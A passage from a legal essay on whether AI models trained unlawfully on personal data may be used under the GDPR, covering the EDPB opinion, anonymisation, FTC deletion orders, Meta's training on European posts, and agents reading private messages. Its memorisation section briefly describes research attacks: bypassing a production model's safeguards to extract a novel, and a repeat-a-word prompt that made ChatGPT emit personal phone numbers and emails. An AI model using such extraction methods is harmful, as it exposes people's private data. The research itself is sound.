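The EDPB replied on 17 December 2024 in Opinion 28/2024, addressed to the national regulators. It covers developers who had no legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, but not other breaches, such as failing to inform people. It also does not analyse the ban on using sensitive data or the compatible-use test, though both often matter for old records.

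### One activity or two

The EDPB set no general rule on whether developing and deploying a model are separate acts. Under paragraph 64, they may be the same processing activity or different ones, and a regulator should first identify the activity it is examining. If a model was trained unlawfully, whether the two phases have separate purposes, and how far the missing legal basis for development affects deployment, depends on the circumstances of each case (paragraph 122).

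The EDPB does not explain why the number of purposes matters here, but it probably determines whether deployment can be judged separately from training. If building and using a model are a single activity, the lack of a legal basis applies to all of it, and the company may not deploy the model. If they are two activities, deployment can have its own legal basis, and the unlawful training becomes one of several things to weigh against it.

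Under paragraph 89, when regulators check the legitimate interests test, they should consider the risks to people in the training set separately from the risks to people on whom the company uses the model, if deployment involves personal data of both groups. A company therefore cannot pass the test just by showing that it treats its current customers well.

### The association uses its own model

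Suppose the housing association trains its model on seven years of complete tenant files, including the letters. It adapts a language model so that the housing officer gets a score and a short written explanation. A former tenant complains, and the regulator finds that the association had no legal basis for using the files, since a model trained only on rents and incomes would have worked nearly as well. During the investigation, a tester types in the opening of an old letter, and the model completes it with the tenant's name and illness. The association still wants to use the model on applicants.

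An order about the training will normally affect the use too. If the regulator orders the association to delete the tenants' data, the association cannot go on processing that data inside the model. If the regulator makes no such order, it has to examine the deployment separately. Where the association relies on legitimate interests, the EDPB wants the balancing test to take the unlawful training into account, for example because it adds to the risks for the former tenants or because they would not expect this use.

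The association would probably lose, because any officer could come across a former tenant's illness and a simpler tool was available. But the EDPB does not say that unlawful training always rules out deployment. Deployment might be allowed if the model had retained a few business telephone numbers and had a reliable filter. The EDPB's position is more lenient than the Norwegian authority's view that NAV could use its model only if it had a legal basis for developing it. National law can also be stricter. The EDPB cites a provision of the Italian data protection code that prohibits the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

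Regulators can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. If partial erasure is impossible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The measure must be proportionate, which depends partly on the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. Regulators may also consider that the developer can retrain the model.

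The association could retrain on rents and incomes in an afternoon, so an order to erase the first model would cost it little. A company that spent hundreds of millions on a general-purpose model could argue that erasure was disproportionate, even though its training set covered far more people. The volume of data counts against the company under the proportionality test, but developers still get some protection if they spent a lot before anyone objected.

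### A letting agency takes over the model

Now suppose that the association licenses the same model to a private letting agency, which installs a copy on its own computers. The agency did not take anyone's files. It is nevertheless a controller for the personal data in its copy and must be able to show that its own processing is lawful. The EDPB expects it to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained the model unlawfully. The agency should look at:

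- where the training data came from, and in particular whether they came from a data breach;
- whether a regulator or court has found that the development infringed the GDPR;
- what risks its use of the model creates for the people in the training set, because higher risks call for a more thorough check;
- whether the model came with safeguards, such as filters, that the agency cannot bypass;
- how serious the developer's breach was, if there was one.

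Some developers must also supply a declaration of conformity under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems. If a high-risk system processes personal data, the declaration states that the system complies with data protection law. Regulators can take the declaration into account, but the EDPB does not regard it as proof, since developers write it themselves.

If the regulator has published its decision against the association, the agency "could not ignore that the initial processing was unlawful" and would find it hard to justify using the model. If nobody has investigated, the agency may do everything the EDPB asks and find nothing wrong, which would put it in a much better legal position even though it would be using the same model with the same letter in it.

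The Dutch data protection authority (AP) has applied this reasoning to the large general-purpose models on which many companies build their products. Its *GDPR preconditions for generative AI* (2025) concedes that such models plausibly contain special category data that developers collected unlawfully, but concludes from the EDPB's analysis that Dutch and European organisations do not automatically break the law by continuing to use them. A stricter view would have made much of the software now sold in the Netherlands unlawful to run, which may help explain the conclusion. However, the conclusion leaves people whose health data went into the models with little protection at this stage.

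The duty to check also has practical limits. *Do LLMs actually store data?*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, points out that examining how someone else trained a language model takes considerable effort. Few letting agencies could do it, and many developers do not publish their training data. The agency would have to rely heavily on regulators and courts, which have made few findings of unlawful training. The best-known European one, Italy's decision against OpenAI, has been annulled.

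### The association makes the model anonymous

In the last of the EDPB's cases, the developer trains a model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone deploys it. For example, the association might reduce its language model to a scorecard with a dozen weights for factors such as rent as a share of income, each based on thousands of tenancies. It tests the scorecard and shows that nobody could learn anything about a particular former tenant from it.

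The EDPB considers that if operating the scorecard involves no personal data from the training set, the GDPR does not apply to that operation and the unlawful training should not affect it. The association or the agency still needs a legal basis for processing the applicants' data it enters, but the past breach does not undermine that basis. So either could deploy the scorecard even though the association trained it unlawfully.

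The association treated the former tenants just as badly as before, since it took the same files without a legal basis. The only difference is that the finished product contains nothing about them. This is decisive because the GDPR regulates the processing of personal data, and it gives a regulator no direct power over the product once the data are gone.

Anonymity therefore matters a lot to a developer, and the EDPB sets a high standard for it. For every person in the training set, it must be very unlikely that somebody could extract their personal data directly from the model, or that the data would appear in its answers, whether or not the user was looking for them. This assessment must take into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. As evidence, a developer can point to its choice of sources, its filtering, and its tests against known attacks, though a test shows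 resistance only to the attacks it covered. If the regulator cannot confirm that the developer took effective measures, it can find a breach of the accountability principle on that ground alone.

Even then, the EDPB says regulators may take corrective measures against the training itself, and its list of measures includes erasing the model. This is hard to reconcile with its view that unlawful training should not affect an anonymous model. The most likely reading is that the breach does not automatically make using the model unlawful, but a regulator could in principle still order the model's erasure. The regulator would struggle to show that erasure was proportionate when the model no longer put any former tenant at risk.

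### A stricter and more exact test

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for public comment until 30 October, explains how to judge whether data are anonymous. Part of the test is whether anyone can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about an individual from the data. Using the data to predict something about a person does not by itself count. In one example, a bank's anonymised loan records show that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and the bank concludes that a new applicant is a bad risk. That conclusion is personal data about the applicant, but the records can remain anonymous because the conclusion comes from a general pattern.

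The EDPB also gives a mathematical way to tell general patterns from traces of a person. Let D be the original dataset, D′ the same dataset without one person's records, and A the process that turns a dataset into a supposedly anonymous product. If people can infer a fact about that person equally well from A(D) and A(D′), the inference does not depend on the person's records. If they can infer it only from A(D), the product relates to that person. For the association, this would mean training the model twice, with and without one tenant's file, and checking whether the tenant's illness can be inferred only from the model trained with the file.

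Three other points in the draft make it harder to rely on anonymity. If a few people in a dataset remain identifiable, the dataset as a whole is not anonymous unless its holder handles their data separately. Data that are anonymous today can become personal data again as techniques improve, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper. Anonymising personal data is also processing that needs a legal basis. The EDPB presumes that the legal basis for the preceding processing also covers anonymisation when both belong to one activity and serve one purpose. An association that trained without any legal basis would therefore have to justify the anonymisation separately.

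The draft also allows the same data to be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another that holds additional information. A user who can only type questions into a chatbot may have no realistic way to extract a letter, while the developer, who can inspect the model's numbers and still has the training files, might do it easily.

### Hamburg's view that language models contain no personal data

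The data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg takes a position that would make most of this testing unnecessary. Its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) argues that a large language model never stores personal data, so breaches during training "do not affect the lawfulness of using such a model".

Its reasoning starts from how these models process text. A program splits text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, and converts each one into a number. In the paper's invented example, "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), the surname becomes "Mü" and "ller". Training adjusts the model's parameters so that, in certain contexts, it assigns a high probability to "ller" after "Mü". The model does not store the sentence itself. Unlike the data in cases the CJEU has decided, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers,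 a fragment like "Mü", or a probability linking it to another fragment, does not point to a particular person or thing.

The Hamburg authority also responds to research showing that models can be made to reproduce their training text. Under the CJEU's case law, data are personal only if someone can identify the person without disproportionate effort and by lawful means. The authority thinks that attacks on language models may fail both tests, because they require expertise, time and usually access to the original training data for comparison, and because bypassing security measures may be a crime in Germany.

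On this view, the letting agency could use the association's language model without checking how the association trained it. Only the association would answer for the training. The letting agency would still have to comply with the GDPR for what its staff typed in and what the model produced. The Hamburg authority cites in support the Danish Data Protection Agency, which compares a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results. That comparison may be one reason the Danish agency is more relaxed than its Norwegian counterpart about training on old files.

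The argument from tokens would wrongly imply that a compressed photograph is not a photograph of anyone, since the file contains only numbers from which a program can construct a picture, with some of the original detail permanently lost. The EDPB holds that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. The Hamburg authority is right that nobody can reconstruct a whole training set from a model, but that does not help a person whose letter the model reproduces intact.

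The point about effort is stronger, but the EDPB's 2026 draft takes a different view. It accepts that a legal ban can make a method of identification unlikely to be used, but not if there is concrete evidence that people ignore the ban. It also gives little weight to the argument that nobody would want to identify the person, since identification can happen by accident.

The Hamburg paper does not bind other German regulators, and in 2025 the federal commissioner (BfDI) opened a *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*. *Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying someone, so whether a model contains personal data depends on how likely users of a particular application are to enter the right prompt. A model that only sorts incoming invoices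 could then be anonymous in that use, while the same model in a public chatbot might not be. This fits the EDPB's relative approach, but it means an agency could lose the benefit of anonymity by adding a chat window.

### What researchers have extracted

The dispute depends partly on how much of their training data models memorise. Much of the recent evidence comes from books, because researchers can compare a model's output with a known text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues gave a model the first half of 100-token passages and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the second half. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce such continuations at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the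 figure was 0.13%.

Those researchers had the model's internal numbers, whereas Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), used the interfaces available to paying customers. They gave each model the beginning of a book and kept asking it to continue. After they bypassed its safeguards, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the same Harry Potter novel almost word for word, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%. Filters and refusals therefore help, but much more at some companies than at others.

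These models' recall of Harry Potter doesn't show that they remember ordinary people equally well. Repetition greatly increases memorisation, and famous books appear in many copies and quotations across the web, while a blog post about a divorce may appear only once. In a 2025 study of membership inference, Hayes and colleagues tried to tell whether a given text had been in the training set of models with up to a billion parameters. Even strong attacks scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

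However, models do output personal data from their training sets. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, until it began to produce other text instead. For about $200 they obtained more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, and 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details, such as telephone numbers and email addresses. The Hamburg DPA objects that the $200 paid only for the queries, not for the researchers' skill or the nine terabytes of text they used to check the results. But someone looking for a particular person's telephone number could check it by calling, without the nine terabytes of text.

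A general-purpose model trained on the web probably poses only a small risk to any one private individual, but the EDPB requires the risk to be insignificant for every individual, and a model fails if even one extraction succeeds. Most such models would therefore have trouble passing. The association's language model is in a worse position because the association adapted it to a small set of private letters. Even the Hamburg authority acknowledges that models fine-tuned for specific tasks sometimes reproduce their training data.

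Developers can reduce the risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single example has much influence on the result. In the EDPB's notation, and with S standing for any set of possible results, it guarantees that:

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less difference a single training example can make. Google's VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters released in September 2025, has an ε of at most 2 and a tiny δ. Any result is therefore at most about 7.4 times as likely with a given training example as without it, apart from a negligible error. Google found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with passages from its training data. This protection reduced the model's quality, and VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The guarantee covers each sequence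 of 1,024 tokens rather than each person, so someone whose details appear in many sequences gets much weaker protection.

### Binding the model to a purpose

The legal philosophers and privacy lawyers who criticise this regime worry more about successful anonymisation than about failed anonymisation. If a company makes its model truly anonymous, the GDPR's rules on the training data don't restrict what it uses the model for, even if it promised the people in the training set something quite different.

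Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating purpose limitation for AI*, illustrate this with a model for detecting depression. Medical researchers may train such a model on patients' data to improve treatment. An employer who later obtains the model could use it to screen job applicants. Data that patients gave to help people with depression would then help keep such people out of work. If the model contains no personal data, purpose limitation does not stop the employer from acquiring it.

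They propose applying purpose limitation to the model as well as the data. Whoever trains a model would have to define its purpose, and nobody, including later owners, could use it for anything else. Part of their argument is that a trained model gives its holder the power to predict things about people who never supplied any data, so individual rights over training data cannot protect those people. The proposal would also settle whether the bans on harmful uses in the European health permit system bind a later buyer of a model.

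The proposal is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose to bind it to. Even a description detailed enough for CNIL would not keep an employer from asking a language model to summarise applicants' moods. The proposal works best for specialised models, which are also the easiest to reuse by mistake. Enforcement is difficult too, because a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download cannot see who uses it. A strict rule would also block good reuse. For example, a crisis helpline might want to use the depression detector to recognise callers at risk. Somebody would need the power to approve this, perhaps under a test like the one for compatible use of data.

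A more basic objection is that the law could protect the job applicant directly, by forbidding employers to infer depression with any tool. An employer who trained a detector on recordings from paid volunteers would harm applicants just as much, and a rule about the patients' model would not prevent this. This is a good reason to regulate hiring, and the AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. But it does not fully answer Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, because the patients also have a claim and might reasonably refuse to contribute to a hiring tool even if it were fair.

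In October 2026, Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, criticised parts of the AI Act in a 78-page paper that the Swedish law firm Lawgent commissioned. According to the firm's summary, *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), Korff thinks that the GDPR already sets strict limits on automated decisions, and that the AI Act adds useful ones if authorities enforce them. But Korff sees no justification for the Act's exemptions for research, pre-market testing, national security and the military. Korff also objects that Article 10, on training data, makes exceptions to purpose limitation and to the rules on sensitive data where people most need those rules.

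The exception for sensitive data is easier to defend than this suggests, because it lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. NAV would have found this difficult when it wanted to check its sick-leave model for discrimination. A ban would protect the people in the test set but leave others to be misjudged by a biased model. Korff's objection to exempting tests before release is harder to answer, because copying, leaking or memorising someone's records can harm them even if the product is never released.

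Korff also welcomes the withdrawal of an EU proposal to change the definition of personal data, and warns that attempts to revive it continue. If the EU narrowed the definition, more models would count as anonymous without any change in the information they retain, and their owners could use them regardless of how they had obtained the training data.

### Orders to destroy models in the United States

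American regulators have dealt with the same problem without asking whether a model is anonymous. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has required several companies to destroy models they built with improperly obtained data. The leading case involved Everalbum, a California company whose app, Ever, stored people's photos and videos.

In February 2017 Everalbum added a feature called "Friends", which used face recognition to group photos by the people in them and was on by default. From May 2018 the company let users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU choose whether to have it. Between July 2018 and April 2019 it told its users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but it stayed on automatically for everyone else, who could not turn it off.

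According to the FTC's complaint, between September 2017 and August 2019 Everalbum extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to make four training sets. It used the technology developed from one of those sets both for "Friends" and for Paravision, its business selling face recognition to other companies. It did not give those customers the users' photos. Everalbum had also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but it kept them until at least October 2019.

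The FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum in January 2021 and made it final in May. Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, and the numerical descriptions of faces it had derived from the photos of users who had not expressly consented. It also had to delete every model and algorithm it had developed, even in part, with users' photos or videos. It paid no fine. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, called the order a course correction because the FTC had previously let companies that broke the rules keep the algorithms they had built.

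Under the EDPB's approach, Everalbum could have argued that it could keep selling its models because nobody could recover a user's face from them. The FTC's order did not allow this defence, because it was meant to deprive the company of what it had gained. Ordering deletion deters unlawful training more effectively, because a developer cannot keep the product by cleaning it up. It is also cruder, since it can destroy a useful model that no longer puts anyone at risk.

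The order had a limited effect on Everalbum. The company had closed the Ever app in 2020 and said it had already released a new face recognition model that did not use Ever users' data. A rich company can replace a model in the same way, and fund the replacement with money it made from selling the old one.

Later settlements extended the practice beyond face recognition. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 Amazon's Ring had to delete models built on customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully, and the education company Edmodo had to delete models built on children's data. The antivirus company Avast agreed in 2024 to delete products derived from its users' browsing histories. The case against the pharmacy chain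 Rite Aid was unusual because it mainly concerned deployment. The company's face recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. The 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using such systems for five years and required it to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them.

None of these cases involved a large language model, and all were settlements, so no court decided how far the FTC's power extends. Companies with more to lose might fight an order in court. A data protection authority can also use the remedy, as South Korea's did against Alipay, and the EDPB's list of corrective measures gives European regulators a similar option.

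The FTC may no longer make such orders. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, it finalised a settlement that required the location-data companies Gravity Analytics and Venntel to delete products derived from people's past movements. No prominent order to destroy an AI model seems to have followed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its existing orders and to seek to change or withdraw any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the FTC cited the plan when it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. The Rytr order did not concern training data, but a commission that withdraws its predecessor's AI orders is unlikely to be eager to have new models destroyed.

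## Users' own posts and messages: Meta and the Irish regulator

Everalbum and OpenAI had already built their models when regulators stepped in. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, told its European regulator about its plans before it trained on Europeans' posts, so authorities and courts could consider whether to permit training before there was a model to delete. Meta already held the data because people had posted it on its platforms, and it could write to most of those users.

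### From the pause to the start of training

Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is its lead authority. In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it wanted to train its large language model on public content that adults in the EU and the European Economic Area had shared on Facebook and Instagram. In June it emailed users about a new privacy policy, due to take effect on 26 June. In *AI hot mess*, an account of the dispute, law professor Pesch writes that users had to work through several documents to learn that Meta would train AI on their content and that they could object.

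The privacy campaign group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, said on 6 June that it had filed complaints in 11 countries. It pointed out that the policy let Meta use any content, public or not. Meta replied within days that it would use only public content and would not train its Llama models on posts by under-18s. It said it needed the data so its AI would reflect Europeans' languages, cultures and history.

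Meta postponed the training after a meeting with the DPC on 13 June, as reported in HmbBfDI's *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024), a press release from the Hamburg data protection authority. In September the DPC put the questions to the EDPB that led to Opinion 28/2024. Meta then revised its proposal, and the DPC consulted the other European regulators and recommended changes. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published on 21 May 2025, lists what Meta did, including:

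- notifying all users in both 2024 and 2025;
- making the objection form simpler and available inside the apps;
- removing identifying details from the data, and filtering both the dataset and the model's output;
- updating its risk assessments, its legitimate interests assessment and a "Compatibility Assessment".

The DPC let the training go ahead without issuing a permit or publishing any legal reasoning. It required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked. The DPC does not seem to have published that report.

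Euronews (2025) reported that regulators in Belgium, the Netherlands and Hamburg had urged users to object if they did not want to take part. Training began on 27 May 2025. It covered public posts, comments, photos, videos and captions, going back to when people opened their accounts. Meta also used people's conversations with its AI features.

Brazil had gone through a similar dispute in July 2024, when its data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' posts and threatened a daily fine of 50,000 reais. The ANPD lifted the suspension at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users and make objecting easier, but kept the data of under-18s out of the training. Brazil and Ireland reached much the same arrangement, in which Meta needs no consent but must notify users and let them opt out.

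### Who could object

Meta's opt-out covers only the objector's own account, which limits whom it protects. If a man posted a public photo of his sister on Facebook in 2014, Meta can still use it when she objects but he does not. HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) advises people in her position to ask the account holder to object, or to request deletion of the photo. Nobody can object on behalf of an institution's account, such as that of a kindergarten that posts pictures of its summer party.

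People without an account can use a separate objection form for data that Meta obtained elsewhere, such as from the public web, but Meta asks them for more details and supporting documents. In May 2025 the Hamburg authority said that users could not object to training on their conversations with Meta's chatbots. Pesch reports that Meta's form covered those conversations by September.

An objection affects only future training because, as the Hamburg authority explained, models absorb training data "irrevocably". This is hard to reconcile with the authority's argument, in a 2024 discussion paper, that language models contain no personal data. Pesch writes that Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, abandoned that view at a court hearing in Cologne five days before Meta started training.

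### The case in Cologne

The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia (Verbraucherzentrale NRW) applied to the Cologne Higher Regional Court on 12 May 2025 for an injunction to stop the training. It challenged only the use of public posts, not chatbot conversations. The court heard the parties on 22 May and rejected the application the next day (case 15 UKl 2/25).

These were summary proceedings, which are meant for urgent cases. Meta had to show only that its factual claims were more likely true than not, and the judges could not refer questions of EU law to the CJEU. They concluded that a preliminary examination revealed no breach, which is weaker than finding that the training was lawful.

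The court applied the three-step legitimate interests test. It accepted Meta's interest as lawful and specific: Meta wanted to offer an assistant adapted to regional habits that could answer questions in real time, help plan a holiday, draft texts and generate images. The court also considered the interest real because training was about to start.

On necessity, the association argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's conversations with its AI, and that it had to justify every item of data. The court disagreed. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Meta had credibly shown that it had examined alternatives such as synthetic data and found them less suitable. The judges also refused to set requirements that no developer could meet, because regulators had already accepted that legitimate interests could in principle cover AI training. Scraping the web instead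 would not have supplied the regional material, and it would have been more intrusive because Meta's safeguards would not have applied.

The weak point in the argument for necessity is how much the posts improve the model. Pesch doubts that anyone, including Meta, knew whether social media posts would make Llama substantially better. If a court accepts that data are suitable without asking how much they add, it will find almost any large dataset necessary.

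### Weighing the training without the use

For the balancing step, the court considered only the effects of training. It said that harm from later use of the AI, such as disinformation or manipulation, was not yet sufficiently foreseeable and that people could take separate action against it. The court did accept that training would no longer be a suitable way to reach Meta's goal if the risks of using the model were so great that nobody could use it lawfully, but it thought this far-fetched.

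This approach is practical because a court asked to stop training next week cannot examine every future use of a general-purpose model. But it leaves out information that matters for training too. Pesch criticises the judgment for not mentioning Llama or what it is for. It would be hard to extract a stranger's post from a tool that transcribes voice messages, but a general model that others can build on offers many more opportunities to do so. The court did count memorisation as a risk of training, but it is hard to judge how serious that risk is without knowing who will have access to the model.

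The court thought several things reduced the harm. The posts were already public and search engines could find them, so training was unlikely to cause new social or professional consequences. Meta removed names, email addresses, telephone numbers, bank details, vehicle registrations and other identifiers, and broke the text into an unstructured mass of tokens. heise's *Cologne ruling* notes that this did not anonymise the data and that faces in photos remained visible. The court also thought a detail that appeared only once would probably get lost among the rest.

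The association replied that these measures would not work in practice and that the opt-out was hard to use. The judges relied on statements from a Meta manager that the form worked, and found it simple enough for an average user. They considered about six weeks long enough to decide, and said that anyone who was unsure could object to be safe. Pesch, who spoke to two people present at the hearing, says that the manager's statements did not meet the formal requirements for sworn evidence under German law, although the judges treated them as sworn evidence.

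The association had also warned that Meta could not easily remove data from a model. The court agreed that this seriously limited the right to erasure. Meta answered that it would leave such data out of future training, and the court accepted that the information would then gradually fade. Leaving data out of future training helps only if Meta retires the old models, and people who have already downloaded a version of Llama can keep using it.

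### Posts from before the announcement

The court also held that users could reasonably expect AI training only on posts they made from 26 June 2024, the date Meta had originally announced. Meta later withdrew that plan, but by then its general intention was clear.

For earlier posts, the court found no such expectation. For a long time, most users knew little about AI or the data it requires. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may have made it foreseeable that companies would scrape public websites, but Facebook and Instagram users had less reason to expect it because Meta's own terms prohibit scraping. A general expectation that Meta would improve its products did not extend this far either. The Hamburg commissioner stressed the difference between AI that improves an existing service and a standalone model that anyone can use. He would have set the date later, at 27 May 2025.

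Yet the court allowed Meta to use the older posts too, because users could object or make their posts private. It gave great weight to Meta's interest, citing the AI Act's aim of making the EU a leader in trustworthy AI. The court acknowledged that people who appeared in others' accounts could do neither, but it considered the intrusion minor enough, given the safeguards, for Meta's interest to prevail.

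The opt-out therefore served as the justification that people's expectations would normally provide. This is defensible for someone who saw the notice, understood it and did nothing, but much less convincing for the sister in the 2014 photo, who did not expect AI training and could not stop it by objecting herself.

### The missing compatibility test

The Cologne court did not apply the compatible-use test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR to old posts, although they seem an obvious case for it, since Meta collected them to run a social network and wanted to reuse them to build a model. The court mentioned Article 6(4) only to say that some writers treat it as a legal basis for AI training, that Meta had not relied on it, and that it does not provide a legal basis anyway.

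The last point is probably correct, but reuse must still pass the test. The court listed purpose limitation among several other duties, said the association had not focused its challenge on them, and remarked that developers could often still comply with them while operating the AI. That may be true of accuracy, for instance, because a company can correct a model's output, but it is hard to see how it could be true of purpose limitation, because Meta already reuses the posts when it trains on them.

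The court considered some of the five factors in its balancing test, such as the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data and the safeguards, but it never asked how closely training Llama was linked to running Facebook. The Hamburg commissioner's distinction suggests that the link was weak, at least for the parts of the model meant for use outside Meta's platforms. Meta gave the DPC a compatibility assessment, but the DPC has not said publicly whether or why it found the assessment convincing.

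### Sensitive data about other people

The association also argued that Meta needed explicit consent for special category data. The court agreed that the training set would certainly contain such data. It also agreed that this brought the whole set within the prohibition in Article 9, under the CJEU's 2023 ruling on mixed datasets in a case that also involved Meta.

For users' own posts, it applied the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". Someone who writes about their depression in a public post must know that anyone can read it. Because only the person concerned can waive this protection, the exception does not cover a post about a friend's depression.

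The court nevertheless decided that the prohibition did not apply to the friend's data until the friend asked Meta to remove it. It took this idea from *GC and Others*, the CJEU's judgment on search engines. It reasoned that large datasets inevitably contain sensitive details, so reading Article 9 literally would make generative AI training impossible in Europe, which the legislators who passed the AI Act could not have intended. The judges were not entirely sure, and said that a court hearing the case in full would have to consider referring the question to the CJEU.

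Commentators disagree sharply on this part. In its commentary *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025), the law firm Freshfields calls the reasoning compelling and thinks a ban would be disproportionate, given the safeguards. Pesch points out that the GDPR does not let companies process sensitive data on the basis of legitimate interests, and calls the argument "wild" for a model with so many possible uses. The legislators' silence is also ambiguous, since the AI Act's narrow exception for correcting bias could equally suggest that they wanted no wider one.

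### Rulings after Cologne

The consumer association had also relied on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on very large platforms, which forbids them to combine personal data from different services without consent. The court held that "combining" means deliberately linking data about the same person, and that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set does not do this. Pesch reports that the judges had said the opposite at the hearing, and that Meta had rejected their suggestion to delay the training by two or three months. The judges' change of view shows that the decision was close.

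Hamburg's authority had written to Meta before the hearing, as the first step in an urgency procedure that could have stopped training on older German data for up to three months (Brandstätter, 2025, *Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training*). The authority dropped the procedure on 27 May, after the judgment. Fuchs still thought Meta should stop, and told Computer Weekly that he expected the CJEU to decide the question eventually (*Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe's highest court*). He said that in the meantime other companies could probably rely on legitimate interests too.

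A second German court took a stricter view of sensitive data, but its ruling had no effect on Meta. SOMI, a Dutch consumer foundation, applied for an injunction on 27 June 2025, a month after training began. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) rejected the application on 12 August because SOMI had known of the plan since April and had waited too long. In remarks that did not decide the case, the court added that the Article 9 ban in principle covers sensitive data about non-users that others post without the non-users' consent, and that a company cannot justify using such data by balancing interests.

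The Schleswig judges also identified a problem with the comparison to search engines. People can search for their own name and ask the search engine to remove a result, but they cannot find out whether Meta's training set contains their data. The Cologne approach therefore requires them to request protection without knowing whether they need it. This seems to be the best argument against extending *GC and Others* to AI training, and the EDPB's draft guidelines do not fully address it.

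The Cologne judgment is final, but only for the summary proceedings. In noyb's *Meta AI* (2025), published on the day of the ruling, Schrems called Meta's breach "quite massive and obvious" and said that an applicant must prove much more for an interim injunction than in an ordinary case. noyb was planning its own EU-wide case and said that if Meta lost, it could owe damages to up to 400 million people. The consumer association told Computer Weekly that it was still considering whether to pursue the main case. No judgment in main proceedings or reference to the CJEU seems to have followed by early December 2026. The Cologne reasoning remains influential, however, and German consumer advocates object that a proposed EU article on AI and legitimate interests adopts it.

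### Agents that may read messages but not learn from them

Meta had promised in 2024 not to train on private messages, but Pesch found an exception in Meta's information on the right to object. Meta's AI could learn from private messages if anyone in the chat chose to share them with it. One participant could therefore decide for everyone else, much as users of Scatter Lab's apps had done in South Korea.

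AI agents make this problem much larger, because an agent that carries out tasks for its user may need access to the user's email, calendar and chats. Suppose a woman connects an agent to her mailbox and asks it to book a family trip. The agent reads an email from her brother saying he cannot fly because of a heart condition, and it needs this detail to choose a train over a plane. If the company then trained its next model on the mailbox, it would also be using the brother's diagnosis for something he knows nothing about.

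The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) reports that several global technology companies, which it does not name, had intended to train their models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private message services. The DPC told them that training on private communications was a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users and did not comply with the GDPR. The companies have committed not to do it.

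The DPC took a less absolute position on special category data, which companies may not train on "unless in full compliance with the GDPR". Several companies have promised not to use it at all. Talks on this and other issues continue.

In practice, an agent may read the brother's email to plan the trip, but the company may not train a model on it. The Irish position is stricter than the Garante's in 2023, which allowed OpenAI to train on users' chats if it relied on legitimate interests and let users object. The DPC does not present an opt-out as a solution for private messages that agents collect. An opt-out would protect the woman who connected her mailbox, but not her brother.

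The DPC has not, however, approved the agents' own access to messages. It said such access raised "significant issues" for people who write to a user without knowing that an agent is involved, and that the statement dealt only with training. Use may therefore need its own limits, such as a rule that an agent must not keep what it reads after finishing the task.

These commitments are not a formal decision, so no court has tested the DPC's view. The DPC did not say which provisions of the GDPR the training would breach. It also did not define private communications, so it is unclear whether the commitments cover, for example, a message that a user copies into a chatbot by hand. The DPC has promised to check compliance and to take further action if necessary, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model has learned from someone's email.

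### Supervision before launch

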